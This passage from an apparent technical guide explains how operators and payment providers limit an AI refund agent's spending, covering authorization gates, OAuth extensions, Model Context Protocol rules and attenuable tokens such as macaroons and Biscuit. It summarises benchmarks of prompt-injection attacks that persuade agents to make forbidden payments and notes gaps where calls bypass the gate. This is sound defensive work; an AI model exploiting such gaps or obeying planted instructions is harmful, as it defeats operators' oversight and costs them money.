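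Version 1.0 checks each call separately, so many small payments could add up to more than the operator intended. Uchibeke planned to add running totals in the next version. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which presents a competing system, also points out that the passport identifies the agent but not the person who sends each message. The passport could show that the refund agent may pay $60, but not that the person in the chat bought the kettle.

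The gate works only if the agent framework checks every tool call with it before running the tool, and blocks the calls it rejects. Uchibeke lists a LangChain callback as a working integration, but Mellafe Zuvic found that LangChain's callbacks do not provide a mandatory veto. Both could be right if the integration stops the call another way, such as by raising an error. An operator can test this by sending a call that the policy forbids and checking whether the tool runs.

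The first evidence for the passport came from a public contest in which people tried to persuade a banking agent to make payments. They succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 under a strict one. This comparison is weak evidence of how well the gate works, because the permissive policy allowed payments to anyone and the strict policy allowed none. The gate correctly let payments through under the permissive policy, and under the strict one it would have blocked legitimate payments too.

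*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, September 2026) reports a better comparison. It replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest against 14 models from 8 laboratories in a simulated bank. In one arrangement, every payment the model requested went ahead if the bank accepted it. In the other, each payment call was first checked against the passport's rules. The model, prompt and tools were the same in both. Of the five policy levels, Level 1 allowed any recipient, Levels 2 to 4 allowed only listed recipients and had spending limits, and Level 5 allowed no payments.

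| Evaluations | Model alone | With the passport check |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 2 to 4, total | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| With a payment request | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| With a completed payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| With a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |
| Level 5, total | 22,320 | 20,109 |
| With a completed payment | 5,362 | 0 |

The results at Levels 2 to 4 matter most because the gate had to allow some payments and stop others. It evaluated 25,640 payment calls at those levels and denied 187: 148 for a forbidden recipient, 17 for an invalid amount, 13 for breaking a limit and 9 for a missing audit code. The agents requested payments about as often in both arrangements, so the gate didn't succeed by discouraging requests. At Level 5, the prompt told the model to attempt payments and the policy refused them all, so the zero there only confirms that the software works.

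Forbidden payments were rare even without the check, at 0.18% of evaluations. All 140 came from 24 of the contest's 790 relevant sessions, and a single session produced 67 of them. Uchibeke therefore calculates the uncertainty per session, which gives an upper bound of 0.38% for the rate with the check in place. Five of the 14 models made no forbidden payments without the check, but choosing one of them may not be enough to protect an operator, because they also requested payments regularly and different attacks might have led them to a forbidden recipient.

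A more serious gap for the retailer is that the main result counts payments to the wrong recipient, while Stripe sends a refund back to the card that paid. The retailer's risk is a refund that is too large, and the 140 would not have included a payment above the limit to a listed recipient. The direct evidence on spending limits at these levels is the 13 calls that the check denied. The check also can't detect fraud that stays within the limits.

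Uchibeke founded the company that develops the passport software, and designed, ran and analysed the benchmark. Others can recount the main results from the released data, which helps catch arithmetic errors but doesn't show how the gate would perform with other attacks, tools or policies. Uchibeke ran each combination once and tested a local version of the rules that was stricter at Level 4 than the published one. A planned human review of some transcripts was not finished.

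### Gaps in coverage and mistakes in the policy

The tests of ScopeGate, OBPE and the passport all sent the agent's calls through the gate. Frameworks don't always make this easy. Khan (2026) tested six frameworks in *Stop Means Stop*. Five of them, including LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows and the OpenAI Agents SDK, could pause an action until someone approved it. But in all five, pausing one action did not hold back another in the same step. For example, the refund agent might propose a $400 refund that needs approval and, in the same step, an email telling the customer that her money is on its way. The email would go out while the manager was still deciding.

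This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models and unmodified frameworks. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the fault had no effect. Khan built an external gate that held every action during a pause, but it too works only if every action passes through it.

Designers can be wrong about whether every path from the agent to the system passes through the gate. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026), a paper on placing the gate in an operating system, claimed that all 123 paths did. A later count found 59 paths, 43 of which passed through the gate, and the author withdrew the claim.

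*ZeroGate* recommends that operators test their deployments. The retailer could try to call the payment provider directly from the agent's environment, with any credentials the agent can reach. It could then switch off the gate and check that no refund goes through by any route, including retries and background jobs.

A gate with complete coverage will also enforce a mistaken policy. Suppose an employee enters a $100 ceiling as 100 when the refund tool counts in cents. The gate will refuse every refund above $1. If the employee enters 100,000 instead, the gate will allow refunds of up to $1,000, and a benchmark that scores decisions against the policy as entered will mark them all as correct. The retailer can catch such errors by having someone else work out the expected decision for a few sample refunds, such as $60, $100 and $101, before the gate goes live.

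### The cost in completed work

A control's effect on legitimate work needs to be tested separately from its security, because a control that refused every refund would also stop every prohibited one. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested a control in 24 matched scenarios. The control eliminated the prohibited actions and raised the benchmark's score for useful work, but the agents made the exact legitimate call no more often than before.

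The reported effects of these checks on ordinary work vary widely. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) cites results for two other designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks. With Progent, which applies rules to tool names and arguments, completion of ordinary tasks fell from 79.4% to 76.3%. With CaMeL, which keeps untrusted data from directing the agent's plan, completion was 77%, compared with 84% without any defence. At the other extreme, *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites monitors that caught most attacks but raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs. These figures come from different tasks and measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the designs.

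How well an operator's check works seems to depend heavily on how well its rule fits the work. When Singh and Srinivasa blocked an agent's network access entirely, it completed 6 of 8 legitimate runs in one set of tasks and 12 of 24 in another. All the incomplete runs needed to upload something, and they succeeded once the agent had a route for approved uploads. Singh and Srinivasa also tried a rule that accepted only one exact text for a report. It rejected two legitimate reports with different formatting, but a version that ignored formatting differences accepted both.

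False alarms can also arise because the gate lacks a fact that the agent has. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examined 22 runs with false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had approved the recipient in ordinary text, but the system's list of approved recipients didn't include approvals given that way. The other seven came from ambiguous policies. The refund agent could have the same problem if a customer bought her kettle without logging in and gave the order number in the chat. A gate whose list covered only the charges on her account would refuse a legitimate refund.

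Delay is a smaller concern. Uchibeke found that the hosted passport service took a median of 53 milliseconds to make a decision, not counting network time. In the later benchmark, a typical exchange with an agent took between 8 and 67 seconds, depending on the model, and the check did not noticeably add to that time.

The retailer can estimate its rate of false refusals before it relies on the gate. *ZeroGate* describes a trial mode in which the gate records its decisions but blocks nothing. A few weeks of ordinary refunds in this mode would show how many legitimate requests the gate would have stopped, but not whether it can prevent a bad one. The retailer's policy already sends refunds above $100 to an employee, and each false refusal would add to that employee's queue. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* warns that tired approvers may start to approve everything.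 If that happened at the retailer, an employee could approve the $5,000 refund.

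## How does an authorization server turn the operator's limits into something the provider checks?

An operator's gate can't stop a request that goes straight to the provider. For the $100 limit to apply to those requests too, the retailer has to get it into the credential or the provider's own records. OAuth offers a standard way to do this through the credential. An authorization server issues an access token that carries certain permissions, and the provider's verifier checks each call against them.

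The retailer's current key does not involve an authorization server. Suppose instead that its payment provider runs a remote tool server for refunds and an authorization server, and that the retailer's runtime must get a token from the authorization server before it can call the tool server.

### A grant for the refund agent

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the steps for tool servers reached over the web. The client, OAuth's term for the program requesting access, is here the retailer's runtime. It first calls the tool server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply points to a document that names the authorization server. The reply should also list the scopes, or named permissions, that the call needs, such as `refunds:write`.

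The client then needs an identifier. The retailer can agree on one with the provider in advance, or use the address of a file on its own website, which the authorization server fetches to get a description of the client. In an older method, which the protocol now discourages, the client registers itself automatically.

The client next requests consent by opening the authorization server's page in a browser, where a finance manager at the retailer signs in, sees what access the program is requesting and approves it. The browser then returns a one-time code to the client. If the reply names the authorization server that issued the code, the client checks that name before using the code. Without this check, a malicious server could trick an agent that uses several authorization servers into sending it a code issued by a legitimate one.

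The client exchanges the code for an access token. It must present a secret it created before the login, so a thief who has only the code can't get a token.

From then on, the client attaches the token to every request. For the $60 kettle refund, the tool server checks that the token is valid and unexpired, that the authorization server issued it for this tool server, and that its scopes cover refunds. If a permission is missing, the tool server's refusal should list the scopes that would be enough.

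### Who vouches for each field in the token

Access tokens are often JSON Web Tokens, signed records that the provider can read without contacting the authorization server. Decoded, the refund agent's token might contain this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.payments.example",
  "sub": "finance-manager-17",
  "client_id": "https://retailer.example/refund-agent.json",
  "aud": "https://tools.payments.example",
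  "iat": 1791360000,
  "exp": 1791360900,
  "scope": "refunds:write"
}
```

The authorization server's signature shows that the server wrote these fields and that nobody has changed them since. But the server based some of them on information from other parties.

| Field | What it records | Who vouches for the fact |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The authorization server that issued the token | The authorization server, through its signature |
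| `sub` | The manager who approved the access | The authorization server, which checked her login |
| `client_id` | The program that asked for access | The retailer, which published the file at this address |
| `aud` | The tool server that may accept the token | The authorization server, acting on the client's request |
| `iat`, `exp` | The times of issue and expiry, 15 minutes apart | The authorization server |
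| `scope` | The permission granted | The manager, who approved it, and the authorization server, which granted it |

The refund amount and charge number arrive in the request itself, not in the token, and only the client attests to them. The token also has no field for the customer, the kettle or the model.

Some providers use a random string as the token instead. The verifier then queries the authorization server for the same facts, which adds a network call to the check.

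### Why a scope cannot express $100

A token with the scope `refunds:write` permits both the $60 refund and the $5,000 refund, because the scope cannot specify an amount. In *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell consider scopes adequate for coarse requests, such as reading someone's profile, but not for a request to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant.

A provider could define a scope called `refunds:max100`, and this would work, since the provider decides how its software interprets each scope. But the provider would need a separate scope for every limit its customers might want. Twenty maximum amounts in ten currencies over three time periods would require 600 scopes.

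The Model Context Protocol allows a partial solution, because a tool server may use a call's arguments to decide which scopes the call needs. The provider could accept `refunds:write` for refunds up to $100 and require `refunds:large` above that. However, the provider would choose the threshold, and it would be the same for every customer. If the server refuses a call because the token lacks a scope, the protocol advises a client acting for a user to request a broader token. The agent's mistaken $5,000 refund would then bring up a new consent page for the manager. If she approved it, the new token would normally carry both permissions, so later large refunds would go through without another consent request.

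### The $100 limit written out

Rich Authorization Requests, the standard that Lodderstedt and his co-authors define in RFC 9396, lets a client send structured data in a parameter called `authorization_details`. The retailer's client could ask for this:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "https://payments.example/refunds",
    "locations": ["https://tools.payments.example"],
    "actions": ["refund"],
    "currency": "USD",
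    "max_per_refund": "100.00",
    "max_per_day": "2000.00"
  }
]
```

If the manager approves, the authorization server can copy the entry into the token. The provider's verifier then compares each refund with `max_per_refund`, allowing $60 and refusing $5,000, whether the request comes from the agent or from a thief who has copied the token.

The provider first has to define the last three fields above, explain them on its consent page and write the code that enforces them. The standard defines a few common fields for any API, including `locations` and `actions`, but none of them holds an amount. Its payment example includes an amount, but as the exact sum of one transfer, not a ceiling. Until the provider defines those fields, the authorization server must reject the retailer's request, as it must for any type or field it doesn't recognise, so the retailer at least finds out that the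 limit isn't in force.

*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) describes another practical obstacle. An authorization server can publish the names of the types it supports, but RFC 9396 gives it no standard way to describe their fields, so client developers have to learn them through separate arrangements with each provider. Zehavi, who works at Raiffeisen Bank International, has drafted an extension that would let clients look up the fields.

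The client writes the request, so if an outside support firm ran the agent, the firm could ask for a ceiling of $5,000. The manager would have to notice this on the consent page and grant less. When no person takes part in the login, the authorization server checks the request against its policy for that client. In either case, the limit depends on the decision made at the authorization server, and the retailer should compare the entry it gets back with the one it meant to approve.

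A correct entry can also lose its effect because the standard combines all the permissions in a token. A second entry that allowed refunds without a ceiling would remove the limit set by the first, and a leftover `refunds:write` scope could do the same. The standard lets each API decide how scopes and detailed entries combine, but recommends that an API use only one of the two.

A token can carry the $2,000 daily limit but not a running total, so the provider has to keep a daily total for the whole grant. If the provider started again from zero with each 15-minute token, the agent could obtain 96 tokens in a day and refund $192,000.

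### Other additions to the token

Three other extensions restrict where a token works, identify who is using it, or make a stolen copy harder to use, but none of them carries an amount.

*Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, RFC 8707) defines a parameter with which the client names the service it wants to reach. The authorization server can then write that service into the token's `aud` field. Suppose one authorization server serves both the refund server and a carelessly run shipping-label server. An intruder on the shipping server could collect the tokens that agents send there and try them on the refund server, which would reject them because their `aud` field names the shipping server. Audience restriction would not have stopped the Drift thefts from Salesforce, because the intruder used the tokens at the service that had issued them.

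Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, specify how a client can trade one token for another, in a way that supports both impersonation and delegation (RFC 8693). Suppose a support employee, signed in to the retailer's help desk, asks the agent to issue a refund. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only the employee, and the provider's log will show that she made the refund herself. Under delegation, the token identifies both:

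```json
"sub": "support-employee-42",
"act": { "sub": "refund-agent" }
```

According to Descope, a company that sells login software, the client's request determines which of the two applies. If the client presents only the employee's token, the result is impersonation. If it also presents a token for the agent, the authorization server can issue a token that carries both identities. The employee's token can list which parties may exchange it.

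Delegation lets the provider tell the agent from the employee and apply a separate rule to each, such as a limit of $500 for the employee and $100 for the agent. It also leaves a record of who acted. But naming the employee and the agent doesn't by itself limit anything. In Okta's payroll test, the authorization server issued a token that exceeded the user's own permissions because nothing made it check them. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that existing standards have no consistent way to represent the acting party across different kinds of token, or to mark it as an agent, so two providers may read the same delegation differently.

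Like the retailer's key, an ordinary access token is a bearer credential. A sender-constrained token works only with a key held by the party it was issued to. In one version, DPoP (RFC 9449), the client creates a pair of keys, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. The client signs a short proof with the private key for each request. The verifier checks the proof and compares the public key in it with the fingerprint. The other version, RFC 8705, uses a certificate that the client presents when it opens the encrypted connection.

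A thief who copies the token then also needs the private key. Whether this would have helped Drift's customers depends on where Salesloft would have kept the keys, since the intruder was already inside Drift's cloud environment. It would not prevent a mistaken refund by the retailer's own agent, which has the key legitimately.

| Extension | Who must support it | Effect on a $5,000 refund by the retailer's own agent | Effect on a thief who has only the token |
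|---|---|---|---|
| Resource indicators | Client, authorization server and verifier | None | Can't use it at another service |
| Token exchange with an agent identity | Client, authorization server and verifier | Refused only if the provider has a rule for agents | Gains only what the token permits |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Client, authorization server and verifier, after the provider defines the fields | Refused | Held to the same limits |
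| Sender-constrained tokens | Client, authorization server and verifier | None | Can't use it |

All three parties have to take part in each case. If the authorization server writes a ceiling into the token but the tool server checks only the scope, the $5,000 refund goes through.

### A delegation token signed by the user

In everything above, the authorization server signs the token. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that the user sign one too. They object that an operator can block some of its agent's actions, but the service the agent calls never learns what the limits are.

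The design uses three tokens. The first is the ordinary identity token a user receives when she signs in through an identity provider. The second identifies the agent and possibly lists its capabilities and known limitations. The third is the delegation token, in which the user authorises this agent to act for her. It references the other two so that nobody can attach it to a different agent, and it includes either an expiry time or an address for checking whether she has revoked it. It can also state the agent's goal, the limits on what it may do and an address where services can log its actions.

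For the refund agent, the finance manager would sign a delegation token containing the $100 limit. The payment provider would check her signature, confirm that the token refers to a valid user and a valid agent, and then apply the limit. Compared with an OAuth token, this gives the provider better evidence that she herself agreed to the limit, and an authorization server could not raise the limit without invalidating her signature. However, she needs a signing key that the provider can connect to her identity, which an ordinary OAuth login doesn't require.

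South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the user's wishes into structured rules, which the user then reviews. They don't think a provider should enforce limits written in ordinary language, because two systems may interpret a phrase like "sensitive data" differently. If the manager wrote "small refunds only", the model might propose a ceiling of $100, which she could correct. The paper proposes a framework and leaves open how reliably models would translate such limits. The provider would still have to write the code that compares a refund with the ceiling, as it does under Rich Authorization Requests.

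### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Under the revision of 28 July 2026, a protected tool server checks tokens. The client must name the tool server it wants to reach in both the consent request and the token request. The tool server must then reject any token that the authorization server did not issue specifically for it.

This check depends partly on the authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that resource indicators bind a token to its audience only if the authorization server supports them. Clients must send the resource parameter even if it doesn't. A tool server that receives a token without an audience must confirm some other way that the token is meant for it.

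The revision made modest changes to authorization. Tabata counts six refinements, all based on established OAuth practice. One confirms that a client's credentials belong to the authorization server that issued them, so the client must not reuse them with another server.

The protocol doesn't allow a tool server to forward a client's token, so the server has to obtain a separate one from the authorization server of the API it calls. Suppose a third company's tool server sits between the retailer and the payment provider. The retailer's client sends token A, which limits refunds to $100. The tool server checks token A and then calls the payment provider with token B, which may allow refunds of any size.

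The provider never receives token A, so only the tool server enforces the $100 limit. An intruder who takes over the tool server can use token B to refund $5,000. The ban on forwarding prevents one service's token from working at another, but because of it, a limit in token A reaches the provider only if someone also writes it into token B.

The tool server could do this through token exchange, trading token A for a token B that keeps the employee's identity and the limit, but the protocol's core rules don't specify how. *OAuth in MCP*, a May 2026 blog post on tianpan.co, cites an open request for such a feature and describes every enterprise integration as using an improvised solution for this step.

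The core rules use existing standards, including resource indicators but not Rich Authorization Requests, token exchange or sender-constrained tokens. A client and a server that follow only these rules use scopes and bearer tokens, so they have no shared way to express a $100 limit. Optional extensions can add more if both sides adopt them.

Authorization itself is also optional. A tool server that runs as a local process should instead take its credentials from its environment, which is how the retailer's current arrangement works. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits, but that figure doesn't show how many servers check tokens.

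### Approval by the retailer's identity provider

In the grant described at the start, the manager approved the connection on the payment provider's page. If fifty employees connect fifty tools this way, the retailer's administrators may not know what has access to what. Many companies have an identity provider, a service employees use to sign in to all their applications, but it is not involved in these connections.

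*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes a way to bring it in. The method, known informally as Cross App Access, requires that both the agent's application and the payment provider already accept logins from the retailer's identity provider. The exchange has four steps.

1. An employee signs in to the agent's application through the identity provider, and the application receives proof of her identity.
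2. The application sends this proof to the identity provider and asks for access to the payment provider. The identity provider checks rules set by the retailer's administrators and, if they allow it, returns a signed grant addressed to the payment provider's authorization server.
3. The application presents the grant there. The payment provider's authorization server confirms who signed it, that it is the intended recipient and that the same application is presenting it, and then issues an access token of its own.
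4. The application calls the API with that token.

The employee sees no consent page at the payment provider. Instead, the retailer's administrators decide whether this application may access this API for this employee, and set the maximum permissions it can have. They can also require her to sign in again with a more secure method before it gets access.

The payment provider keeps the other decisions. It chooses which identity providers to trust and must configure each one in advance. It decides which of its accounts matches the employee, whether to honour the grant, whether to give less access than it allows, and how long its token lasts. Its verifier still checks every call.

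Because the provider issues the token, an administrator who withdraws approval doesn't cut off access immediately. In the draft's examples, the grant lasts five minutes and the access token lasts 24 hours. An agent that obtained its token just before the administrator acted could keep making refunds for another day, unless the payment provider revoked the token sooner.

The grant can carry the same `authorization_details` as before, so the retailer's administrators could set the $100 ceiling once for every employee. The payment provider would still have to define the fields, and the draft lets the provider's authorization server modify or drop entries under its own policy. The server must return what it granted, so the application can stop if the ceiling is missing.

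Cross App Access fits some refund agents better than others because the grant always names a user. The draft's main example is a company's employees, though it also covers customers who sign in through an identity provider that both applications trust. The retailer's customers have no accounts at the payment provider, so the user named in a refund would be an employee. When a customer asks for a refund at three in the morning, there may be no employee signed in. An identity provider may accept a longer-lived token from an earlier login, but the refund would then be made in the name of an employee who is off duty.

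The grant also doesn't reliably identify the agent. Parecki and colleagues reserve an optional field for the agent's identity but leave the rules for filling it to later work. They warn that a client might combine a valid user's token with an unrelated agent's token. The application's own identifier isn't enough either, because if a support firm ran ten agents under one identifier, the payment provider could not tell which one requested the refund.

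The standards body's OAuth working group had adopted the specification, but it was still a draft in May 2026. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026), a developer's blog post, reports that the Model Context Protocol released an extension based on the draft on 18 June. The protocol's extensions are optional, so the release shows that developers can build such connections, but not that any payment provider accepts them.

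## Can an operator narrow a credential without asking the provider?

In the OAuth arrangements described so far, an authorization server writes every limit into the token. Suppose the refund agent starts a second agent, or sub-agent, just to handle the kettle refund. To give the sub-agent a token that covers only that refund, the refund agent would have to go back to the authorization server. Some token formats instead let the holder make a narrower copy without contacting the server, which is called attenuation.

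The retailer can do this only if its payment provider already issues tokens in such a format, and it can add only conditions that the provider's verifier can evaluate. The retailer's current API key cannot carry conditions, so every copy grants the same access as the original.

### How a macaroon carries the $100 limit

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a format of this kind for cloud services. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of caveats and one message authentication code. A caveat is a condition that the verifier must find true before accepting a request. A message authentication code is a short value computed from a secret key and some text. Nobody can feasibly compute the right code for a text without the key, or recover the key from a code. HMAC is a standard way to compute the code.

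Suppose the payment provider issues macaroons, and the kettle's charge is number 4417.

1. The provider picks a random root key K, which it keeps secret, and an identifier that lets it find K again. It computes a code from the two and sends the retailer the identifier and the code, s0. This macaroon permits any refund on the account.
2. The retailer appends the caveat "amount <= 100 USD". It computes a new code, s1, using s0 as the key, and leaves s0 out of the new macaroon. It gives this version to the refund agent.
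3. The refund agent appends "charge = 4417", computes s2 using s1 as the key, and gives the sub-agent the identifier, the two caveats and s2.
4. The sub-agent sends this macaroon to the provider with a request to refund $60 on charge 4417. The provider looks up K, recomputes the whole chain from the listed text and compares its result with s2. If they match, it checks both caveats against the request.

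```
s0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount <= 100 USD")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "charge = 4417")
```

Suppose the customer's attachment misleads the sub-agent into seeking a full refund of her $5,000 order. If the sub-agent deletes "charge = 4417" from the list, it needs the code s1 for the shorter list, but it never received s1 and can't compute it from s2. Changing "100" to "5000" also fails, because the provider's recomputed chain would no longer end in s2. The sub-agent can append "amount <= 5000 USD" and compute a valid code for it, but every caveat must hold, so the $100 limit still applies. A credential limited to this customer's charges, rather than to charge 4417, would have allowed the $5,000 refund.

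The provider learns about the added caveats only when the request arrives. If it doesn't recognise one, it can't confirm that the caveat is met, so it refuses the request. This is safer than writing "maximum $100" in a request's free-form metadata, which a provider may store and ignore. A misspelt caveat would stop the retailer's refunds, so someone would soon notice. The provider still has to apply the limit to calls that omit the amount.

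The computation is fast. In the 2014 prototypes, a Python program took about 55 microseconds to add a caveat and 96 to verify a macaroon. López-Alt (2013) formally studied the design's security in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*. Such proofs cover the cryptography, but not whether a provider interprets "amount" correctly.

### Conditions that another service checks

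The provider cannot tell whether the kettle is cracked, so it cannot evaluate a caveat about it. The third-party caveat, Birgisson and colleagues' main innovation, lets the retailer name another service that must confirm a condition before the provider accepts the request.

Suppose the retailer wants its returns desk to accept each claim first. The retailer picks a fresh key, D, and encrypts it together with the condition so that only the returns desk can read them. It also encrypts D under the macaroon's current code, which the provider can recompute. It then adds both encrypted pieces to the macaroon as one caveat.

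The sub-agent sends the returns desk its piece. The desk decrypts it, looks at the customer's photographs and, if it accepts the claim, returns a "discharge" macaroon, built from D the same way the provider built the original from K. The desk can add caveats, such as "amount = 60 USD" and an expiry five minutes away. The sub-agent then ties the discharge to the main macaroon by hashing their codes together, so a dishonest service that receives the discharge can't reuse it elsewhere. The provider then recovers D, checks the discharge and applies its caveats too.

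The provider needs no relationship with the returns desk and never learns what the desk confirmed. A thief who copied the sub-agent's macaroon would still need a discharge, so the retailer's check would apply even to requests that bypass its gate.

The $2,000 daily limit could work the same way. A counting service at the retailer would issue each discharge for one amount on one charge, and only while the day's total stayed within $2,000. Someone could present a discharge twice before it expired, so the provider would also have to enforce single use, perhaps through a caveat that fixes the request's idempotency key. The retailer would lose the convenience of working offline, because no refund could go through while the counting service was down.

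### Public-key tokens: Biscuit and the Agent Identity Protocol

Checking a macaroon requires the root key K, and anyone with K can also create a macaroon with no caveats. Birgisson and colleagues therefore expect only the service that issued a macaroon to verify it. This works when a single payment provider issues and checks the refund agent's token. But if a third company's tool server also had to check the token, the provider would have to give that company K, which would let it forge refund tokens with no caveats.

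Biscuit, a later format, avoids this with public-key signatures, which one party makes with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. Biscuit's documentation describes a token as a chain of signed blocks. The provider signs the first block together with a new public key, and sends the matching private key with the token. To narrow the token, the retailer adds a block containing its condition and another new public key, and signs it with the private key it received. It then gives the sub-agent the token and only the newest private key. The sub-agent can add a block but can't replace or remove the retailer's without the private key that the retailer withheld.

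Biscuit also has its own language for conditions, a version of the logic language Datalog. A refund limit might read `check if amount($a), $a <= 10000`, with the amount in cents. *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (Clever Cloud, 2021), written by Biscuit's developers, explains that a macaroon's caveat, by contrast, is just a string of bytes, so each service has to design its own way to write and test conditions.

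A faulty signature scheme can allow forgery even when it uses public keys. According to NIST's *CVE-2022-31053*, version 1 of the Biscuit specification had a flaw that let attackers forge valid signatures. Biscuit has since replaced that signature scheme.

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) builds the Agent Identity Protocol on Biscuit. A Biscuit shows which conditions apply, but its throwaway keys don't identify the agents that passed it along. In Prakash's protocol, each agent has a lasting or temporary identity and signs its block with its own key. The block records who is delegating to whom and why, and it narrows the permissions. For the kettle refund, the retailer would sign an opening block that permits refunds, and the refund agent would add one that names the sub-agent and its task. The sub-agent could add a final block reporting the result, though by default that report is only the sub-agent's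 own claim.

| | Macaroon | Biscuit | Agent Identity Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can verify | The issuer, or anyone it gives the root key | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Anyone who can look up the signers' public keys |
| Who could forge a broader token | Anyone who can verify one | Only someone with the issuer's private key | Only someone with the private key behind the opening block |
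| What the chain records | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions, the agents involved and a reason for each delegation |
| Added size per narrowing | The caveat's text | A block with a signature and a public key | 340 to 420 bytes in Prakash's tests |

In Prakash's protocol, the person or system that starts the delegation signs the first block. The payment provider would therefore have to accept that the retailer's signing key has authority over the retailer's account. With a macaroon, the provider would instead recognise a token it issued itself.

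Prakash measured token size and verification time on one Apple M3 Max computer, with 100 runs at each depth.

| Delegations in the chain | Size (Python) | Size (Rust) | Verification (Python) | Verification (Rust) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 444 bytes | 520 bytes | 0.110 ms | 0.188 ms |
| 1 | 832 bytes | 940 bytes | 0.178 ms | 0.292 ms |
| 2 | 1,172 bytes | 1,316 bytes | 0.248 ms | 0.403 ms |
| 3 | 1,512 bytes | 1,696 bytes | 0.315 ms | 0.516 ms |
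| 4 | 1,856 bytes | 2,072 bytes | 0.379 ms | 0.625 ms |
| 5 | 2,196 bytes | 2,448 bytes | 0.447 ms | 0.745 ms |

Even the longest chain fits easily within the 8 KB limit Prakash gives for a web request's header. In ten runs in which one agent delegated to another, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol took 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2.75 seconds. In 2014, Birgisson and colleagues thought a public-key version of macaroons might be too slow, because creating one RSA key pair took 54 milliseconds. With the faster signatures Prakash uses, speed is no longer a strong reason to prefer macaroons.

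The security results are harder to interpret. The protocol's verifier rejected all 600 attacks, but these were six kinds of attack repeated 100 times each. A verifier with fixed rules should give the same answer each time, so the evidence is closer to six tests than 600. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds. The other two broke rules that ordinary tokens don't have, which limit the number of delegations and require a reason for each one. Prakash designed both the protocol and the attacks, and hasn't tested the protocol in production.

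The protocol's "budget" field has the same gap as the detailed OAuth entry, because it sets a ceiling for one token but doesn't keep a running total. Prakash leaves the software running the agents to add up their spending, so the $2,000 daily limit would again depend on the operator.

### AgentCap: every link must still be valid

Suppose the retailer discovers at 10:00 that the refund agent is following instructions a customer planted, and cancels that agent's token. The sub-agent's token, which was derived from the refund agent's, doesn't expire until 10:05, so a verifier that checks only signatures and expiry times would keep accepting it for five minutes.

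*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system for authorising agents' tool calls that closes this gap. Its gateway traces the agent's token back to the original. At each delegation, it checks the signature, confirms that the token is no broader than its parent and looks for a cancellation. The gateway repeats these checks on every call and allows the call only if every token in the chain is valid, so the sub-agent's next call after 10:00 would fail. Verifying a three-level chain took a median of 151.4 microseconds.

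The gateway needs current information about cancellations, which a token can't carry. With macaroons, a provider can delete the root key from its database, but this cancels every copy. Cancelling only the sub-agent's copy requires either a list of cancelled tokens or a third-party caveat that needs fresh confirmation. Prakash's protocol mostly relies on tokens that expire within an hour.

AgentCap allows less narrowing than macaroons do. A delegated token must keep its parent's action and resource, and only its lifetime, number of calls and number of further delegations can be reduced. The refund agent therefore couldn't turn a token that covers any charge into one that covers only charge 4417. The call limit doesn't restrict the dollar amount, so a token limited to one call would still permit a $5,000 refund unless another rule stopped it.

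In the delegation tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Suresh and Gao also ran the whole system on the AgentDojo benchmark. The attack success rate fell from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4, while completion of ordinary tasks fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points, respectively. Each condition was run once. The benchmark figures reflect all of AgentCap's checks, including one on where an argument's value came from, so they don't measure the benefit of delegation chains. Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately run organisations to future work.

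### What the holder can't change alone

A holder can write any condition, but the provider has to supply the facts needed to check it. The *Authorization Model* documentation for Certified, a project that uses Biscuit, lists facts such as the client's identity, the service name, the web path and the type of request. A holder could limit a token to one client or to requests that write data. But the listed facts don't include an amount, so the verifier couldn't check a condition that caps refunds at $100 and would refuse every refund.

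Common OAuth fields don't solve this. Madden's slides on macaroons (2024) describe using them with OAuth, with scope, audience, expiry and key binding as caveats, but none of these holds an amount. The slides also list the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons. Even if two payment providers both accepted macaroons, the retailer might have to write the same $100 limit differently for each.

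Attenuation also leaves the original token as broad as before, so the $100 caveat does not limit the refund agent if it can read the original macaroon. If the tokens stolen from Drift had been macaroons, Salesloft could have restricted its working copies to its own network addresses, but an intruder who found the stored originals could still have used them from anywhere.

The retailer can reduce this risk by adding the $100 caveat as soon as the macaroon arrives and deleting the original. Nobody could then recover s0 from the narrower copy, though anyone who can log in to the retailer's account might be able to get a new macaroon from the provider. The retailer also has to add the caveat before giving the macaroon to the agent, because a misled agent might never add it.

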